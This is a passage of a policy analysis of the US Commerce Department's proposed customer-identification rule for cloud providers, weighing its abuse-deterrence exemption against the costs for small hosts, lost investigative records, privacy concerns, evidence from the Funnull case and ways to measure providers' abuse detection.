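|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Spread over millions of accounts | Spread over a few thousand | Large |
| Abuse team | Full-time specialists | One person, perhaps part-time | Large |
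| Legal staff | In-house lawyers | An outside lawyer paid by the hour | Large |
| Data on past abuse | Thousands of closed accounts | A few dozen | Large |
| Government contacts | Regular requests from investigators | Few or none | Large |
| Resellers | Many, some of them abroad | Few, or the host is itself a reseller | Small, in most cases |

Data volume matters because a provider can recognize a warning sign only after seeing it or hearing about it from someone else. Suppose 1% of abusive accounts share an unusual login setting. A small host that closes 30 abusive accounts a year would see the setting about once every three years and would have no reason to think it meant anything. A large cloud provider that closes 30,000 would see it 300 times a year and could build a reliable rule from those cases.

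A small host has some advantages in detection. Its employees may recognize regular customers, and it may sell only two or three products, which makes unusual activity easier to define. If it sells dedicated servers to 80 local businesses, it might run an excellent program with a spreadsheet and a telephone. Commerce could have approved such a program, but the proposal includes no example suggesting that it would.

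Small hosts would have faced legal costs under either program. The Department of Commerce assumed that a lawyer would spend ten hours reading the rule, at least 16 reviewing an updated identification program and five reviewing the annual certification. That is at least 31 hours, or $4,867 at $157 an hour. A small host would probably pay an outside lawyer a higher rate. An exemption might have required even more legal advice, because the host had to persuade Commerce under a vague standard and could face penalties for a false statement.

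Government contacts would have counted because cooperation with law enforcement was one of the Secretary's five factors. A large cloud provider could describe hundreds of investigations it had helped with, while a host that had never received a request could only promise to cooperate. This difference may be a poor measure of how well either company deters abuse, since a host might receive no requests because few of its customers are attackers.

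Size is a disadvantage mainly when it comes to resellers. A large cloud provider might have to oversee hundreds of them to keep its exemption, while a host that sells only directly to customers would have none to oversee. But small companies are often resellers themselves, and American resellers needed their own identification program or exemption.

#### Waiting for a decision

The lack of a deadline for Commerce's decisions would also have affected small firms more. A large company could build an identification program while it waited, then drop it if Commerce granted the exemption. If the coalition member's estimate of a year's engineering work is right, a small company would have had to start almost as soon as Commerce published the final rule. The company would already have paid to set up identity checks by the time Commerce approved its deterrence program, so the exemption could save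 it only the yearly costs. It might reasonably decide not to apply.

#### Competition for customers

An exempt provider could also have opened accounts without asking foreign customers to prove who they were. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected identity checks to drive customers to foreign providers. The same reasoning applies to two American providers if only one is exempt. A customer in Brazil who wants a $10 server might choose an exempt cloud over a small host that asks for a passport.

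This could have been a larger disadvantage than the cost of the checks. Its size would depend on how much customers mind being checked, and the coalition gave no figures on that. Some business customers might prefer a host that verifies everyone, because attackers who share their network can damage the network's reputation and cause other companies to block its traffic.

### Ways to make the exemption work for small providers

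Commerce could have made the exemption easier for small firms to use while keeping them subject to the rule. Commenters suggested several ways to do this, and other parts of the proposal contain another.

#### Published templates

A template would give a small host a model program with common red flags, suggested responses and a form for the annual notice. The FTC published a similar template for low-risk businesses under the Red Flags Rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition requested examples of red flags, which could have formed the basis of a template. Voci wanted Commerce to guarantee an exemption to any provider that followed agreed best practices.

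A template alone would save a host a modest amount of money. If it cut the time to write a program from 80 hours to eight, the host would save about $8,500 once, but would still need someone to look at suspicious accounts every week. The guarantee would be worth more, because the host would know what Commerce would accept before spending anything.

A template for hosts would also have to be more demanding than the FTC's, because a small host is not necessarily at low risk. It could include default settings, such as a daily limit on trial accounts per payment card. A host could change a default if it explained why.

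#### A safe harbor for small providers

The safe harbor that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed for mass-market services would help many small hosts, but it depends on the size of the customer, not the provider. The largest cloud provider in the country could use it for its cheapest servers, while a ten-person company renting powerful machines to corporations could not use it.

For services outside the mass market, the coalition would have let providers rely on a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless they had specific reasons to doubt it. With a foreign company, providers would have needed only to make two good-faith requests for information about its owners at first, then one a year. These terms would have helped a provider with no compliance staff. But an attacker could have given a false name or ignored the requests, and the provider would still have met its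 obligations.

A narrower safe harbor could have covered only providers with fewer than a set number of accounts, and only if they took specific steps. For example, a host might have to block outgoing email from new servers, limit trials per payment card, answer abuse reports within a day and keep activity logs for 90 days. A small staff could do all of this, and Commerce could check it by asking for a few records.

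Any size limit would create problems near the threshold. With a limit of 5,000 accounts, a host with 4,900 would have a reason to stop growing or split in two. Voci proposed tiers based on size, complexity, products and risk, which would make the change more gradual. The Chamber suggested basing the method on the census system for classifying industries. Size standards tied to that system may be too broad for this purpose. Commerce used a limit of 500 employees to classify resellers as small, but a hosting company with 400 employees can surely afford an abuse team. The number of accounts would be a better measure, because a few people can rent out thousands of servers with automation.

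#### Shared services

Shared services, such as the proposed consortium, would make up for small hosts' lack of data. A host could send the consortium coded login keys or card numbers, and the consortium would warn it if any matched an account that another provider had closed.

The remaining work might be manageable. If the host received five warnings a week and spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 87 hours and cost roughly $10,200 a year. This is far less than a half-time employee, although the host would also have to pay any membership fee and the cost of connecting its systems.

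Small providers may also hesitate to share threat information with other companies or the government. According to Voci, sharing it can increase their legal liability and raise privacy problems, which discourages them from looking for abuse in the first place. A consortium would therefore need legal protections and standard contracts as well as software. If the largest cloud providers paid for the consortium, they could end up choosing its data formats, fees and membership rules. Reserving board seats for small hosts would reduce this risk.

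#### Adopting an upstream provider's program

The Department of Commerce asked whether small resellers might find it harder to develop their own identification programs. They would have been able to comply with the identification rules by adopting the original provider's identification program instead, but they could not have adopted its deterrence program to obtain an exemption.

Letting resellers adopt deterrence programs too would make sense because the original provider often has better information about the servers. Suppose a web design agency resells servers to 60 customers. The cloud provider that owns the servers could monitor traffic and shut down a server that was attacking other networks. The agency could watch for suspicious sign-ups, contact customers and respond to complaints. Under a written agreement, each company would be responsible for its own part of the work.

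Commerce could also save time by reviewing a cloud provider's program and standard reseller agreement once, then inspecting a sample of the resellers. If a provider had 300 American resellers that each applied separately, and two officials spent ten hours each on every application, the reviews would take 6,000 hours. This approach would be more selective than the coalition's request to extend a provider's exemption to everyone who sold its products, because resellers would have to accept specific duties.

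The agreement would need to protect the reseller's business. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition described customer information as a valuable asset that resellers guard closely, and warned that resellers could undercut themselves by giving it to their suppliers. A cloud provider that also sells directly to the public could use a reseller's customer list to approach those customers. The reseller could avoid this by identifying each customer to the provider by a code number and revealing the name only when an investigation required it.

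Adopting an upstream provider's program would not help a small host that owns its servers, because it has no upstream provider. It also might not cover a company that resells cloud capacity and runs a few machines of its own, if Commerce copied the words "only a reseller" from section 7.302(b). These companies would still need their own programs, and would gain more from a template and a working consortium.

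## Objections that the exemption would lose identity records or increase monitoring

One objection to the exemption is that investigators would lose records of who had rented a server. Another is that providers would watch their customers more closely, or give the government more customer data, to win Commerce's approval. A change that addresses one objection can strengthen the other, because investigators want providers to keep records that privacy groups would rather they deleted.

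### The argument from lost records

The Department of Commerce (2021) gave the planned rules two purposes, deterring foreign attackers and assisting investigations of them. An identity check can assist an investigation even when it fails to deter an attacker, because the provider keeps a record of anyone who passes the check. The department chose the two-year retention period in its 2024 proposal so that law enforcement could obtain the record later. The record would include the customer's details, a description of the identity evidence and how the provider checked it, and the IP address and time of each visit to the account.

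These duties belong to the customer identification program, so an exemption would remove them. Suppose an attacker rents a server in May, copies a hospital's patient records to it and closes the account in June. The hospital discovers the theft in October. A provider with an identification program would still have the account's identity records, while an exempt provider could have deleted all its records of the account in July without violating section 7.306.

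An abuse deterrence program also produces records, but mostly about accounts that raised a red flag. In this example the provider noticed nothing. Its records would therefore contain the least information about attackers who evaded its monitoring, who would also be the hardest for investigators to find by other means.

Poor records could also weaken Commerce's special measures. Before restricting accounts from a foreign country, the Secretary would have to consider evidence that attackers had obtained American cloud services there, and exempt providers could supply less such evidence.

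#### Who wanted the records

The closest known argument to this one came from commenters who wanted no exemptions in 2021, but Commerce did not name them or mention lost records among their reasons. No named commenter is known to have opposed the exemption on this ground, although the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* counts 522 submissions in 2024.

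According to Commerce's summary, many commenters in 2021 asked for rules that would help law enforcement obtain domain name registry and registrar data, which had become harder to get since the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, wanted to find the people who run pirate sites. In a 2021 filing, it asked for identity checks on all customers, including Americans, and for providers to keep the information accurate while the account was open. It also wanted a way for outsiders to report false identities, the closure of accounts whose owners did not correct them, and fines for providers that broke the rules. *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*, from the copyright news site TorrentFreak, describes the filing. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Stricter Online Identity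 Checks to Catch Pirates* reports that the association later sought stricter checks through a trade agreement with Indo-Pacific countries.

TorrentFreak's article on the 2021 filing mentions no position on exemptions. But a deterrence program would have given rights holders much less than identity checks would. The executive order defines malicious cyber activity as activity that compromises or impairs computer systems, networks or the information on them, which does not obviously cover a site that streams films without permission. A host could therefore run an excellent deterrence program without acting against the site. Rights holders could use an accurate customer name in a copyright case even if it was collected for another purpose, because American copyright law already lets them require online services to identify suspected infringers.

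*Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argued more generally that the law works poorly when courts and police cannot locate offenders. It added that cloud providers may have too little reason to fix the problem, because they collect the fees for anonymous accounts while someone else usually suffers the attacks. The center favored a small set of checks at sign-up, followed by repeated verification, and warned against requirements so broad that they would discourage new companies. Its summary does not mention exemptions either, though a preference for light requirements could be compatible with them.

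#### Whether the replies are convincing

Supporters of deterrence programs reply that identity records are of little use when customers give false identities. The Motion Picture Association's experience partly supports this argument. It told Commerce that malicious actors "almost always misrepresent their identity" to providers, but it concluded that checks should be stricter.

Even an accurate record can lead to the wrong person if someone has hijacked the account. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a presidential advisory committee's finding that most malicious actors route their activity through at least one intermediary.

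But some records in the file can help investigators even if they don't know who the customer is. If one stolen card paid for servers at three providers, investigators could link the accounts without knowing who used the card. Access times might also link them. The reply is therefore a weak argument against keeping access and payment records, though it is a good one against relying on names and documents.

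The other reply is that Commerce would have considered a provider's cooperation with investigators before granting an exemption, but cooperation helps only if the provider still has records to hand over. A warrant also cannot recover a record that the provider never made or has deleted, which weakens the argument in the Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that police can already obtain customer data with a warrant. A provider might keep more logs because it expected Commerce to judge its cooperation, but the proposal did not require this.

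### What civil-liberties groups said about the exemption

The two best-known civil-liberties comments barely discuss the exemption. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights nonprofit, does not discuss it. In the summary of its comment, the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, cites section 7.306 only when discussing the liability of senior managers. Both groups criticized the collection of identity data, but that does not mean they supported the exemption.

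CDT's main concern about identification was the paperwork ordinary customers would have to provide. A driver's license does not prove that someone is a "U.S. person", because foreign visitors can get one. Providers might therefore ask Americans for a passport or green card. Commerce required only a description of the evidence, but CDT expected many providers to keep copies to show auditors that they had checked. It asked Commerce to make providers destroy the documents promptly after confirming that a customer was a U.S. person. For foreign customers, it wanted providers to keep less information for a shorter time.

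The Global Network Initiative warned that stored customer data would attract government orders and attackers. It urged Commerce to avoid harming civil society organizations and marginalized people around the world.

The Consumer Choice Center objected more directly to the exemption, arguing that paragraph (d), on cooperation with law enforcement, would give companies an incentive to volunteer information about their customers. It was right about the incentive, but it overstated the text when it wrote that the paragraph forced providers to give access to forensic information.

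### How voluntary cooperation would have been

Paragraph (d) calls cooperation "voluntary", but the matching factor in paragraph (e) is simply the "extent of cooperation". If only voluntary help counted, a provider would get no credit for obeying a court order and would have to do more than the law required to earn any. Omitting "voluntary" might therefore put less pressure on providers, because they could also get credit for answering valid orders quickly and completely.

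The information must relate to "identified" malicious activity, which should rule out a request for data on every customer in a country. The Stored Communications Act sets a further limit.

CDT explained that many cloud providers fall under the act, so the government generally needs legal process to get customer records from them. A subpoena is enough for much of this information, but IP address records may need a court order. Providers may disclose records without legal process in some cases, such as when the customer consents, when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, or when disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. CDT raised the act in connection with the AI training reports, but the same limits would apply to forensic help under section 7.306.

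The law therefore leaves less room for voluntary disclosure than the Consumer Choice Center feared, though some pressure to disclose would remain. A provider could interpret an exception too loosely, or stop challenging requests that seemed too broad. Suppose Host A and Host B each receive 20 requests for customer data, five of which lack the necessary legal process. Host A answers all 20, and Host B answers only the 15 that have it. If Commerce measured cooperation by the share of requests answered, Host A would score 100% and Host B 75%, even though only Host B protected its customers' legal rights.

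The consultation process could have added to the pressure, because the officials consulted included the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose departments contain agencies that ask providers for data. A provider that had argued with federal investigators might worry about what they would tell Commerce. That worry would continue after approval, because Commerce could revoke the exemption.

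This would matter more for providers that saved more from the exemption. A large provider that saved millions of dollars a year would have a strong reason to avoid a dispute. A small host that saved little could refuse a request and, at worst, would have to start verifying identities.

Commerce could have reduced the pressure on providers to disclose customer information without legal process by stating that they would never lose credit toward the exemption for insisting on it. It could also have given credit for help that reveals nothing about a customer, such as explaining how to read a log or preserving existing records while investigators apply for an order.

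### Whether the exemption would have led to more monitoring

The proposal set no upper limit on monitoring, so a provider unsure of what Commerce would consider robust enough might have collected more data than it needed. According to 2021 comments cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, providers already use automated tools to analyze metadata and compare an account's activity with its past behavior. Even if nobody reads the files on a newspaper's server, the metadata might show when a source connected and from which country.

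The exemption would also have freed providers from several duties that protect customers, because Commerce required them for identification programs but not for deterrence programs.

| Protection for customers | Identification program | Deterrence program |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can see customer data | Required | Only as an aim of privacy-preserving methods |
| Notice about disclosure of identifying information | Program must cover it | Not mentioned |
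| Redress for honest customers who fail a check | Required | Not mentioned |
| Methods that avoid linking data to individuals | Not required | Required where feasible |

The lack of redress is probably the most serious gap. If a provider wrongly suspends an account for suspicious activity, the customer could lose a working website, whereas someone who fails an identity check at sign-up usually has nothing running yet.

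Customer records shared within a consortium might also reach the government. Private matching can limit what companies learn about each other's customers, but Commerce did not prohibit ordinary sharing. The part of the Stored Communications Act that the Global Network Initiative quoted covers disclosure to government bodies, so a provider might share records with another member, which might then report what it learned to an agency. Kelly and Saade's advice to keep agencies out of the consortium would reduce this risk, but the consortium would still need rules on what its members could pass on.

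### The privacy gained by collecting fewer documents

Identification would have required providers to hold data on many people who had done nothing suspicious. Suppose a provider has 50,000 foreign customers, and each year 15,000 leave and 15,000 new ones join. With a two-year retention period, it would eventually hold identity files on 50,000 current customers and 30,000 former ones. If it instead ran a deterrence program that flagged 1% of current accounts each year, it would open about 500 abuse files annually. The program would still monitor everyone, but a data breach would expose far fewer identity records.

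ITIF warned that hackers might target cloud providers to steal scanned identity documents. Customers can't change a stolen date of birth the way they can a password. CCIA (2024) added that some foreign governments might demand the data that American providers and their foreign resellers collected, and that others might copy the rule to target dissidents, journalists and human rights workers.

Monitoring would have continued with or without an exemption. Many providers already watch for abuse, and Commerce expected companies with identification programs to describe how they detected malicious activity. Most customers would therefore realistically have faced either monitoring alone or monitoring plus identity checks. The exemption looks better for their privacy, provided it did not lead to much more monitoring or disclosure.

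The benefit is less certain for people with good reasons to hide their identity. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected identity checks to be especially hard on people living under repressive governments. But a dissident who signs up through a virtual private network and pays with a prepaid card can look much like an attacker, so an exempt provider might flag the account and ask for identification or close it.

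Commerce could have addressed much of both objections by requiring exempt providers to keep a few types of records, such as access times, IP addresses and payment references, for perhaps a year. It could also have required providers to release these records only under legal process and to let suspended customers appeal. Investigators would then have useful evidence about accounts that monitoring had missed, without providers storing passport scans. Customers would still lose some privacy, because a year of access records can show where they live, work and travel.

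## Evidence on identity checks and abuse detection

The exemption would have worked as intended only if a provider's own program could deter attackers about as well as identity checks did. Neither supporters nor critics had much data on this. The main official study came from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of private-sector experts, in September 2023. Since then, the most detailed evidence has come from a criminal network that rented servers from American clouds. Several governments have also published advice on vetting customers.

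### The 2023 advisory committee report

In December 2022 the White House asked NSTAC what companies were doing voluntarily about foreign attackers' use of American infrastructure, and what kept them from doing more. According to NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the White House wanted to keep "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", so the committee did not start from a neutral position on regulation. A subcommittee heard from about 60 briefers at companies, government agencies, banks and research groups. It relied on their accounts and collected no abuse data of its own.

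Cloud companies had a large part in the work. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon co-chaired the subcommittee with Hock Tan of the technology company Broadcom, and an Amazon Web Services (AWS) employee was one of the working group's three leaders. Of the 35 people listed as leaders or members, nine worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, and none worked for a small hosting company. Nine members, three of them from AWS, also gave the subcommittee evidence as briefers. Three other briefers came from the Institute for Security and Technology and one from the Cyber Threat Alliance, so the two organizations' later plan for a consortium is not fully independent support for the same ideas. The full committee approved the report unanimously, according to Nextgov's *White House panel recommends public-private task force to protect domestic infrastructure* (2023).

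NSTAC concluded that requiring providers to verify foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse. Briefers argued that the attackers who worry investigators most, such as those backed by foreign governments, are also the best at posing as Americans or taking over others' servers. NSTAC found no fast and accurate way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, and it expected a rule aimed at foreigners to give attackers another reason to disguise themselves.

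NSTAC based this judgment on expert opinion. It acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones, and that the scale of the abuse was poorly documented. It could not obtain data to compare cloud providers with banks. Some government briefers thought identity checks would improve threat monitoring, but another admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. One company said customers did not want to hand over the extra information required by a foreign government's identity rules. NSTAC did not report whether abuse fell after those rules were imposed.

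NSTAC also wrote that wider adoption of the practices it preferred "should help", but it gave no before-and-after figures from any provider.

Some details in the report support identity checks. NSTAC noted that criminals seek out certain resellers partly because they ask for little proof of identity, which implies that checks are some obstacle. Its examples of good practice include verifying identities when vetting resellers and refusing accounts whose postal address, telephone number and internet address do not match. The dispute was therefore partly about who should decide when to check identities.

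NSTAC advised the government to set up a task force with industry to agree on a framework of best practices, and to assess the results before Commerce required providers to collect data. The framework could have become the standard for the exemption, and the task force would have considered how smaller providers could pay for adopting it. The advice was sensible, because the practices were still unsettled when Commerce published its proposal about four months later. It also suited the cloud companies on the committee, because it would have delayed identity checks until the task force finished.

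### Whether identity checks deter capable attackers

The most detailed recent case is Funnull, a company based in the Philippines that provided infrastructure for hundreds of thousands of scam websites. The Treasury Department sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, in May 2025. According to the department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals. American victims of the scams reported losing more than $200 million.

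In *Infrastructure Laundering*, the security company Silent Push counted more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Funnull seems to have used "account mules", people who open or acquire accounts on someone else's behalf. Amazon replied that the accounts were fraudulent and that it never received payment for them. Zach Edwards of Silent Push told Krebs on Security (2025), a cybersecurity news site, that Amazon would not say whether the users had hijacked accounts, used stolen payment cards or done something else.

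How far the case counts against identity checks depends on how the mules got their accounts. If they opened new accounts with stolen cards, a demand for documents might have stopped some of them. If they took over existing accounts, a check at sign-up would have screened the original owners instead. If they signed up with their own genuine papers, they would have passed the check.

The price of verified accounts may also make identity checks work best against the attackers who matter least to national security. If Funnull had needed a separate verified account for each of 1,400 addresses and could buy them for $100 each, it would have paid $140,000. That is tiny beside the victims' losses, although much of what they lost presumably went to the scammers who used Funnull's services and not to Funnull itself. An extra $100 would matter much more to a petty criminal who wants one $10 server.

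*SecuritySnack* (2026), by DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet threats, describes continued growth since December 2024 in websites selling fraudulent accounts. This suggests that attackers can easily buy their way past sign-up checks, but it could also mean that the checks have become strict enough that criminals pay others to get through them.

Knowing a customer's name helps only if companies act on it. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* found that some companies had not promptly banned Liu's accounts after the sanctions, which prohibit Americans from doing business with him. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (April 2026) reported that the network was still using Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft through account mules. These findings do not test Commerce's rule, because nobody knows how many of the mules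 would have failed its checks.

Government guidance gives some support to identity checks. In November 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), three other American agencies and agencies from five allied countries published *Bulletproof Defense*, on "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly rent infrastructure to criminals and do not cooperate in good faith with complaints or court orders. *Bulletproof Defense* recommends that internet service providers establish "know your customer" capabilities to make it harder for such hosts to lease from them. The suggested checks include authenticated proof of identity, company details and a one-cent bank payment. Providers could also require applicants to send them a verification code, because these hosts often use contact details that can only receive messages.

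The agencies claim only that vetting makes it harder for bad customers to get service, and they give no figures on how many it turns away. AWS contributed to the guidance but may not have endorsed every recommendation. The advice is voluntary and concerns companies that lease infrastructure to rent it out again. Providers have more to check about these companies, and more reason to check it, than they do for a customer who wants one cheap server. The agencies also recommend traffic analysis, intelligence sharing and blocking criminal networks for set periods, such as 90 days at a time, so they evidently see vetting as an addition to abuse detection.

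Identity checks are also limited when criminals rent servers through a middleman. In January 2026 Microsoft described RedVDS, a service popular with criminals that rented its servers from at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands. Even a perfect check by one of these companies would have identified only whoever ran RedVDS, not the people using the servers. Commerce's proposal would have made foreign resellers identify their customers, but RedVDS advertised that it kept no activity logs, so it probably would not have kept honest identity records. Monitoring would also have been difficult, because each hosting company could see only its own share of the servers.

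### Whether providers' own programs catch abuse

Funnull is also the best public case for judging detection, and the results are mixed. By January 2025, Amazon and Microsoft had removed nearly all the addresses that Silent Push had found, most within a few weeks and some within days. But Funnull kept acquiring new ones, and had been renting from Microsoft since at least 2021.

Silent Push thought the companies should have spotted the pattern. Funnull connected its rented addresses to its clients' websites through a few of its own domain names, which outsiders could look up. A provider that watched for new connections to those names could have linked accounts that otherwise looked unrelated. Amazon replied that it had already been suspending the accounts before it saw the research, and that it had reason to because the abuse cost it money. It also complained that the researchers had never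 used its reporting channel, and that it had learned of their findings from a journalist. Both Amazon and Silent Push had an interest in the dispute, since Silent Push sells tools for tracking networks like this one.

There are signs of improvement. In its 2026 follow-up, Silent Push found that addresses behind one of the network's domain names, some of them Amazon's, were staying in use for only about a month. Before that, one Amazon address had stayed in use for seven consecutive months of 2025 and another for five. Cloudflare addresses remained connected to a different domain name for more than 14 months. The shorter periods could reflect better detection, but the network had also begun changing its infrastructure faster and had grown from nine main domain names to more than 175. The periods are approximate because a domain name can keep pointing to an address after the provider has closed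 the account.

Outsiders also cannot see the accounts that a provider blocks at sign-up. Suppose Funnull made one successful attempt for each of its 1,200 Amazon addresses. If Amazon had blocked 10,000 other attempts, about 11% of all attempts would have succeeded, compared with about 92% if it had blocked only 100. Silent Push would have counted 1,200 addresses in either case, so its count shows that Amazon's program had gaps but not how large they were.

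Even quick removal may be too slow for some kinds of abuse. Some groups flood websites with traffic and move from one cloud account to the next. Richard Hummel of NETSCOUT, a network security company, told Krebs on Security that such attackers have "already done their damage" even if they keep a server for only an hour. A fake investment site needs to stay online longer, because scammers first have to win a victim's trust. Removing its server after a day could disrupt the fraud, although Funnull helped its clients switch quickly to new addresses.

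Detection by the provider matters more if victims cannot defend themselves. Hummel said that organizations cannot simply block a whole cloud provider, because a single address may serve thousands of websites. Amazon denied that cloud addresses are harder to block than others. But CISA and its partners also warned that blocking networks that lease servers to bulletproof hosts could cut off legitimate traffic.

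Amazon and Microsoft are presumably the kind of companies that Commerce would have exempted. If a persistent criminal network could keep returning to them, smaller providers might do worse, since NSTAC thought smaller providers were unlikely to have the same resources and expertise. But Funnull may have preferred the large clouds for their speed and reputation, so the case does not show how a small host would have coped.

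### Whether a regulator could measure the difference

A trial could give a useful estimate of how much identity checks reduce abuse, even though nobody can count abuse that goes undetected. Suppose a host has 20,000 new foreign customers, asks a random half for identity documents and monitors everyone in the same way. Over the next year, it finds 100 abusive accounts among the unchecked customers and 60 among the checked ones. The checks appear to have reduced abuse by 40%, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

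The true effect might be smaller than the measured one. An attacker who is asked for a passport could apply again until the system puts them in the unchecked group. Attackers skilled enough to pass the check may also hide better from monitoring, so the host would miss more of them. Even an imperfect trial would be better evidence than anything NSTAC had.

Official work on measurement has focused on whether companies adopt good practices. NSTAC returned to this subject in *Measuring and Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2024). According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the committee proposed a center in the Commerce Department to develop better metrics for which organizations had adopted such practices. These metrics could show that a provider had installed a detection tool, but not that fewer attackers used its servers.

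The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires many online services, including hosting companies, to publish yearly reports on complaints about illegal content and how they responded. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025. Reporting is not limited to the largest companies, as two much smaller infrastructure providers published theirs together in Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026). Dataweb Global's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* gives the number of notices, the median time to act and the number of actions taken. Commerce could have asked exempt providers for similar figures.

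A reporting duty does not guarantee useful numbers, though. The French internet provider Free reported the same figure, 1,334, for notices, actions under the law and actions under its terms of service. It gave its median response time as 48 hours, which is also the longest its staff normally take. Both could be true only if at least half the cases took the full 48 hours, so Free probably reported its target instead of a measurement.

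The European reports also contain little information about abuse that providers find themselves, and finding such abuse is the main purpose of a deterrence program. Akamai (2026), which runs a large content delivery network, noted in its report that it has no duty to moderate content on its own initiative. The reports cover illegal content in general, so a regulator would have to separate cyberattacks from matters such as copyright complaints.

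### Measures that could support an exemption decision

Commerce could have asked applicants for evidence of results as well as a description of their program. Counts of closed accounts are too ambiguous to show results. The AI company Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the next six months (Anthropic 2026), and the increase could reflect either more abuse or better detection. Other measures would be more informative, but providers could manipulate all of them.

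#### Time to suspend an abusive account

A shorter response time generally means less harm, but the figure depends on which event the host measures from. Suppose a server starts attacking other networks at 10:00 on Monday. Someone complains at 10:00 on Wednesday, the host confirms the abuse at 10:00 on Thursday, and it suspends the account an hour later. The host could report a response time of one hour from confirmation, 25 hours from the complaint or 73 hours from the first attack. Commerce would need to require hosts to report the time from the first attack wherever logs or outside evidence showed when it began.

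An average or median can also hide serious failures. If a host closes nine accounts within an hour and leaves a tenth running for seven months, its median is still under an hour. Commerce could also ask for the slowest cases. Neither measure would include accounts that the host never discovers.

A strict time limit could encourage hosts to suspend customers before investigating properly. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* says that investigations vary in length because they vary in complexity. NSTAC warned that acting on a false alarm could seriously harm an innocent customer. Commerce could therefore track how many suspensions a host later reverses, though a host could keep that number low by making appeals difficult.

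#### Repeat registrations

Commerce could also measure how often customers return after a provider closes their accounts. If one network opens 150 accounts and 50 other attackers open one each, the provider can report 200 closures even though it has dealt with only 51 attackers and failed to keep one of them out. Edwards similarly criticized Amazon, expressing surprise that it had caught Funnull's addresses more than 1,200 times without connecting them to the same network.

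The easiest way for a provider to game this measure is to avoid comparing payment details or login keys across accounts. It will then find few repeat customers and appear to have solved the problem. Even a provider that does compare them will count too few, because account mules make each new account seem to belong to a different person. Commerce could get a more accurate figure by giving every provider that applies for the exemption the same matching rules and checking a sample of closed accounts against outside research.

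#### Response to outside reports

Outside reports are harder for a provider to control, so Commerce could measure the share of valid reports that led to action within a day or two. But many reports are not valid. ARIN, the registry that manages internet addresses in North America, received 39 fraud reports in the third quarter of 2026, and 31 of them were outside the scope of its process (ARIN 2026). Counting every report could lower a provider's score for correctly rejecting irrelevant complaints, but a provider allowed to decide which reports are valid could reject the difficult ones.

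A provider could also reduce the number of reports by making them hard to file. CISA and its partners observed that some bulletproof hosts demand burdensome documentation before considering a takedown request. Or a provider could count only reports sent through an official form. Silent Push's findings reached Amazon through a journalist, so they might not have counted. Commerce could have sent a sample of verified reports through several channels and tracked what happened to the reported accounts and any others the same customer controlled.

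For small hosts, all these figures would vary a lot by chance. Suppose a host receives only ten valid reports a year and, over the long run, acts promptly on 80% of them. Without any change in its program, it would score 100% in about one year in nine and 60% or less in about one year in eight. Commerce would need to combine several years of results or review the individual cases before using such a score to grant or revoke an exemption.
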